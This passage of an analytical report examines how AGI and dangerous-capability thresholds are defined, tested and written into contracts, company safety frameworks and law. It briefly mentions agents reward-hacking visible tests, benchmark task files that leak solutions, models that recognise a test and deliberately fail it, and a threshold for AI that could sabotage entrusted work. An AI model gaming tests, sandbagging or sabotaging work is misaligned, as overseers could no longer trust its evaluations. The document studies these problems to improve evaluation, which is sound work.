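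Models can practise on many imitations of well-known psychological tests, but new questions help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could guess missing parts of a question, which is a sign of memorisation. They succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. Testers should also require one system to take all the tests under the same harness rules. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 points, so a developer who wants the AGI label has to raise the score in every domain where the model is weak. But losing a single point is enough to avoid the label, so the definition is a poor trigger for duties.

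A company can game the efficient-learning definition by giving its model practice that nobody outside the company can see. The test therefore needs hidden tasks that differ in kind from the published ones, as most of the private ARC-AGI-3 games do. If developers are allowed to use a special harness, they should have to submit it before seeing the tasks, so that it can't contain a strategy for them. Testers should also run each model with the best general-purpose harness available, because a low score with a restrictive one is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

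Long autonomous tasks are expensive to make, so a suite contains few of them and each has a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot* argues that an early version of METR's suite had only six tasks that took people two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained on such contests could have lengthened its model's horizon without making it better at most other work. Choices made after the test also affect the result. METR (2026) estimated that capping the length of its tasks at eight hours would shorten 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

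Automatic scorers add the risk of reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) checks for it with two sets of tests. The agent can see the tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that combine features as a real user would. A much higher score on the visible tests suggests that the agent worked to pass them rather than to meet the user's needs. Testers also have to close obvious loopholes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four of the agent benchmarks the team used were exploitable, in some cases because the task files still contained a record of the solution. The team removed these records and checked its own runs for cheating.

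At present, the definition based on autonomous work with an automatic scorer is probably the easiest of the four to game for a high result, and the one requiring full marks in ten domains is the hardest. The ten-domain definition is the easiest to game for a low result.

Independent testing would help with all four, but testers depend on the companies for access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every new model promptly, and skips some.

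Using several measures makes gaming harder if the rule for combining them suits the purpose. Suppose there are three independent tests, each with a threshold of 80 and a standard error of 3. If a company gains a right only when its model passes all three, a model with a true score of 78 on each test has a 1.6% chance of passing. If passing any one test triggers a duty, a model with a true score of 82 on each has only a 1.6% chance of avoiding it, but a model at 78 has a 58% chance of triggering it by mistake. A regulator could accept that error rate if the first duty were only to undergo more tests, but not if it were to withdraw the model.

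### When training for the test builds the capability

A developer accused of training for a test can reply that people learn skills the same way. A medical student who prepares for a broad enough set of exams ends up knowing a lot of medicine. Likewise, if a benchmark were a fair sample of all paid work, a company could get a high score only by building a model that does most paid work, and it would be strange to call that gaming.

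This argument is sound if the test covers the whole capability, the tasks stay hidden and the scorer is hard to fool. It fails when a developer can raise the score more easily than by improving the capability. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. By the rule that Cronbach and Meehl reported for coaching in schools, the gain on ArenaHard came mostly from preparation for one kind of test.

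The argument works best for economic definitions, because employers who want their accounts done don't care how the model learned to do them. It also works for autonomous projects and most of the abilities on psychologists' lists, if the tasks are varied enough. It does not work for Chollet's definition, because training a model on every kind of puzzle makes it more skilled without showing that it learns efficiently.

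A broad test also does not protect against a deliberately low score. If a definition requires full marks in every domain, a developer can avoid the label by losing a point in any one of them, and each extra domain adds another opportunity to do so.

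## AGI and narrower capabilities as thresholds in contracts, commitments and law

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Safety policies and laws mostly avoid the term and instead set thresholds at particular dangerous abilities or at the amount of computing used to train a model.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

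*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which left AGI out of the deal. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The reported profit test of about $100 billion gave Microsoft some protection, but it came from an undisclosed agreement between the companies.

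In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also gained access through 2032 to models built after AGI, so it would have lost less from a declaration than before, though a declaration would still have changed a lot. The last column of the table shows the terms that replaced these in April 2026.

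| | October 2025 terms, before AGI | October 2025 terms, after the panel verifies AGI | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Continues through 2032 without exclusivity | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Azure loses exclusivity | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until 2030 at the latest | End | Not mentioned in the announcement |
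| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues | Ends | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The revenue share was reportedly about 20%, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft stood to gain from delaying the declaration. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict of interest, because Microsoft would have indirectly owned about 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it. The panel could have blocked a premature declaration, but under the published terms it had no role until OpenAI made one. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use.

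Another part of the agreement relies on computing power, which is easier to measure than AGI and doesn't require a theory of intelligence. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing limits set well above what developers then used to train leading models.

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement did not give the definition. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said that they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. A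 research team can leave a goal undefined until then, but doing so in a contract would let one party choose the standard after seeing the result.

Two months after the joint statement, the companies dropped the condition. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been removed. Four months later, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, no payment in the published terms depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

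The end of the clause doesn't prove that AGI is unworkable as a trigger. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft feared this might breach their contract. Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't include the companies' reasons or specify whether the panel still has any function. But each revision made the AGI verdict matter less. In 2025 the companies added outside verification and the end dates of 2030 and 2032, which limited the stakes of any dispute about AGI, and in 2026 they kept the dates but removed the AGI trigger.

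### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI also commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A promise meant to prevent a dangerous race has to take effect before anyone has built AGI, and this trigger can because it is a forecast. But the Charter does not specify who makes the forecast. OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's secret research, and it would lose its own business if it judged the competitor to be close.

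The promise is also weakest in a close race. Suppose three safety-minded companies each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but no single project has a better-than-even chance, so no company has to stop. A trigger based on the whole industry's chances would apply in this case, but it would not identify which company the others should help.

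It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the principles OpenAI published in April do not mention stepping aside for another project (Euronews, 2026). In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those principles.

### Company safety frameworks

In 2023, Anthropic published the first framework linking safety measures to a model's dangerous capabilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not use AGI as a threshold.

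Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses another if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop *new* weapons of this kind. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would seem to add little, because everyone would already have last year's.

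The third threshold concerns systems that could plausibly sabotage the work people entrust to them, with irreversible effects. It depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, since a model with no access to anything important can't do much damage. One company could therefore meet the threshold while another with an identical model does not.

The fourth threshold covers automated research, and for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective computing grows ninefold.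 Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic added that explanation in April because readers had found that the previous wording could mean either thing. In February, Anthropic (2026) had admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The policy that Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December does not specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

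Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold's definition includes progress that Anthropic expects. This allows precautions to start early, but it also means that no test score could have shown outsiders whether Anthropic was right.

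The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each. A model reaches the critical level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. One of them is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

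The three companies therefore define automated research quite differently. A model that doubled the pace of AI progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up. To cross Google's, a model would have to replace one research team after another at Google's prices. A government that required precautions "once AI research is automated" would have to choose among these definitions, just as it would have to choose a definition of AGI.

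Anthropic has also made a commitment similar to the one in OpenAI's Charter. It applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay its work as needed. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would have to estimate its competitors' progress, and the commitment would not slow it down in a close race.

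### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" models but does not use AGI as a legal category either. It defines general-purpose models as those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties for these models, including evaluation and the reduction of serious risks, apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

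The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

Engineers often estimate the computation used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 120 billion parameters, training takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption applies.

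California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in that framework. New York's RAISE Act, amended to bring it closer to California's law, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, and neither law uses AGI as a trigger.

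| Threshold | What people measure | What it stands for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Test results, trials and expert judgement | Specific ways a model could cause severe harm | The company |
| EU AI Act | Training computation, or other evidence of capability | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced general models | The Commission, after hearing the developer |
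| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training computation and revenue | Large developers whose models might cause a catastrophe | The legislature sets the figures |

At the start of December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, but if one passes, officials will have to decide what counts as dangerous or as growth in capability, and developers will have a strong interest in what they decide.

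### Computing power as a first filter

A regulator can apply a computing threshold before a model exists, because developers plan how much computing to buy before training. Officials can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. A model that recognises a test can deliberately fail it, but it can't change how much computing was used to train it. The threshold also spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

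Suppose that 1,000 new models appear in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A computing threshold selects 50 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If a full evaluation costs $1 million, testing the selected models costs $50 million instead of $1 billion. But the tenth dangerous model goes untested, however carefully the 50 are evaluated. The threshold therefore needs an exception, like the Commission's power to designate models that look dangerous for other reasons. The American computing thresholds have no such exception.

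Computing power is a poor measure of capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later by one that took about 4 × 10²³, far below the European threshold. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on the answers of a large one. And much of a model's performance now depends on how much it reasons when people use it. For instance, more reasoning effort alone, without further training, greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

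The threshold can also be wrong in the other direction, since a badly trained model may use a lot of computing and do very little. This matters less when crossing the threshold only triggers an evaluation, which will show that the model is weak. A ban on training above a certain amount of computing would be much harder to justify, because no evaluation would follow to correct the mistake.

### How testers set a pass mark

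To use a threshold such as "significantly help", an evaluator has to turn it into a test result. Examination boards have long had to do this for professional licences. In a method described by the psychologist William Angoff in 1971, experts imagine a candidate who is barely good enough to pass. For each question, they estimate the probability that this candidate would answer correctly, and the sum of these probabilities is the pass mark.

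To set the pass mark for a hacking test with 100 tasks, experts might imagine a system that is only just dangerous and estimate how many tasks it would complete. If they expect it to succeed at 90% of 40 easy tasks, 60% of 40 moderate ones and 20% of 20 hard ones, the pass mark is 36 + 24 + 4, or 64. This method is reasonable for nursing exams, because examiners have worked with many barely competent nurses. Nobody has the same experience with barely dangerous AI, so the experts' estimates may differ widely, and evaluators should publish how much they differ.

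Another method is to give the hacking tasks to professionals who can break into a well-defended network and to students who can't, and compare their scores. If the professionals average 75, the students average 45 and both groups' scores are equally spread out, a pass mark of 60 separates them with as few errors as possible. Evaluators then don't have to imagine candidates, but they do have to assume that a score means the same for a person as for a model. A model might score 60 by solving many isolated puzzles and still be unable to combine the steps of an attack.

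For thresholds about helping people, an experiment is better than either. Researchers could randomly assign novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, with or without the model. If 10% succeed without it and 25% with it, the 15-percentage-point difference directly estimates how much the model helps, though someone still has to decide whether that is "significant".

Whatever the method, a score close to the pass mark is weak evidence of which side a model is on. Suppose again that the pass mark is 80 and the test has a standard error of 3 points. If nothing else is known about the model, a score of exactly 80 means its true score is equally likely to be above or below the mark. Averaging repeated tests narrows the range of uncertain scores, but the evaluator also needs a rule for deciding cases within it.

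### How costs set the threshold for action

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous system and F the cost of a false alarm. If the regulator does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. If they act, it is (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability p that the system is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, rather than wait until danger is likely.

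The rule also gives a score at which to act. The table uses the same example, with a line at 80 and a standard error of 3. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and that all true scores were equally likely before the test.

| Decision | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act at a probability of | Act at a score of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order more tests | 99 times | 1% | 73.0 |
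| Add safeguards | 9 times | 10% | 76.2 |
| Choose between two equally costly errors | Equal | 50% | 80.0 |
| End a contractual right | One ninth | 90% | 83.8 |

The same test can therefore support several decisions, each with its own pass mark. For the contract, a "miss" means failing to recognise that the system has passed the line. The last row applies if wrongly ending somebody's rights is nine times as bad as ending them late. If a single AGI threshold triggered both safety measures and the end of a licence, either the safety measures would start too late or the licence would end too early.

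The rule can be applied to automated research using METR's October estimate that the rate of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies within METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times, there was about an even chance that the rate had at least doubled. If missing a doubling is nine times as bad as taking precautions too early, then under the rule Anthropic should have taken precautions once the estimate reached about 1.5, assuming similar relative uncertainty. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline is a period that began in March 2024, while the baseline in Anthropic's policy is progress made without significant help from AI.

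The rule's weakness is that people disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm mostly harms the developer, for example by delaying a release, while a miss mostly harms the public. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a higher threshold than a regulator would. If the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any restriction. The best reply is to let low probabilities trigger light measures, such as further testing, and to require stronger evidence for burdensome ones. This works only if the light measures can reveal the danger in time.

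### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

Since the parties bear different costs, it matters who controls the threshold. Aguilera Briones (June 2026) offers a way to examine this, called DAF-AGI, as part of the comparison of definitions described earlier. A user first rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people applying its test would agree on the result
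- whether it requires breadth across different kinds of task
- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether it specifies the standard or group of people for comparison
- whether its results stay comparable over time

The user then separately audits who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether anyone can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine these into a total, because technical excellence could then offset control by the company that the definition benefits.

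No definition got the highest rating on all five criteria. The definitions based on human cognitive abilities and on efficient learning were each rated high on three and partial on two, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter was rated partial on all five. These ratings concern how well a definition can settle a public dispute, not whether it is valid, and nobody has yet tested whether other raters would agree with them.

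The audit is more useful than the ratings because it relies on facts that outsiders can often look up. In the Microsoft clause, authorship, interest and certification were at first concentrated in OpenAI. The 2025 agreement moved part of the certification to outsiders. Microsoft and OpenAI could also renegotiate when the arrangement no longer suited them. A country that copies a company's definition of AGI into its own rules has no such say in the definition, and the company may later change it without consulting that country.

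Anthropic's framework has more checks than the early clause, but the company still holds most of the control. Anthropic writes the thresholds, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version. They can publish their disagreements but can't overrule Anthropic's final decision.

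Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, legislators wrote the threshold, and the Commission can revise the computing figure and decide whether a model qualifies. Developers therefore have much less control, although they can contest the Commission's decision and officials still depend on them for much of the evidence.

### Which definitions can support which decisions

A contract needs a verdict that neither party can reasonably dispute. Of the four kinds of definition, the one based on economic work suits contracts best, provided the parties fix the mix of tasks in advance and name independent professionals to grade the results blind. Such a test would measure the work the parties care about, even if it did not establish general intelligence. The parties should also set a final date, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did. The ten-domain definition would be a bad choice, because a party that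 wanted to deny AGI would need to find only one missing point.

Safety measures need early warning and can tolerate false alarms, so specific dangerous capabilities are better thresholds for them than any definition of AGI. A system could help make a biological weapon long before it could do most jobs, so waiting for AGI would needlessly delay the response. Tests of autonomous work can help if they cover a dangerous activity, such as hacking or AI research, and require only a low success rate. But a fixed number of hours would be an unreliable legal threshold, because the growth of time horizons (the length of tasks that systems can complete) is much better established than their absolute length.

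Tests of efficient learning should not trigger legal duties by themselves. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated within about six months, so a law that named it would have been out of date before most legislatures could amend it. Results from such tests are better used as a reason to examine a model more closely.

The best argument for also keeping a general threshold is that a list of specific dangers includes only those somebody has thought of. Capabilities tend to rise together across models, so a large improvement in general ability is evidence that a model may also have gained abilities nobody has tested. Anthropic's threshold for AI research already works partly this way, since it depends on progress in "aggregate capabilities" and is meant to catch several dangers developing quickly at once. Some political aims are also general. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published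 on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which nobody could enforce with a list of weapons and hacking skills.

A general threshold could be set fairly low if crossing it led only to a broad search for dangerous abilities. A false alarm would then lead to some weeks of unnecessary testing, and it would matter less that the measure combined abilities in a debatable way. Tests for specific dangerous abilities would still be needed. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index, yet OpenAI determined that Astra's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level. A regulator who waited for the general score to rise would have had no reason to examine Astra.
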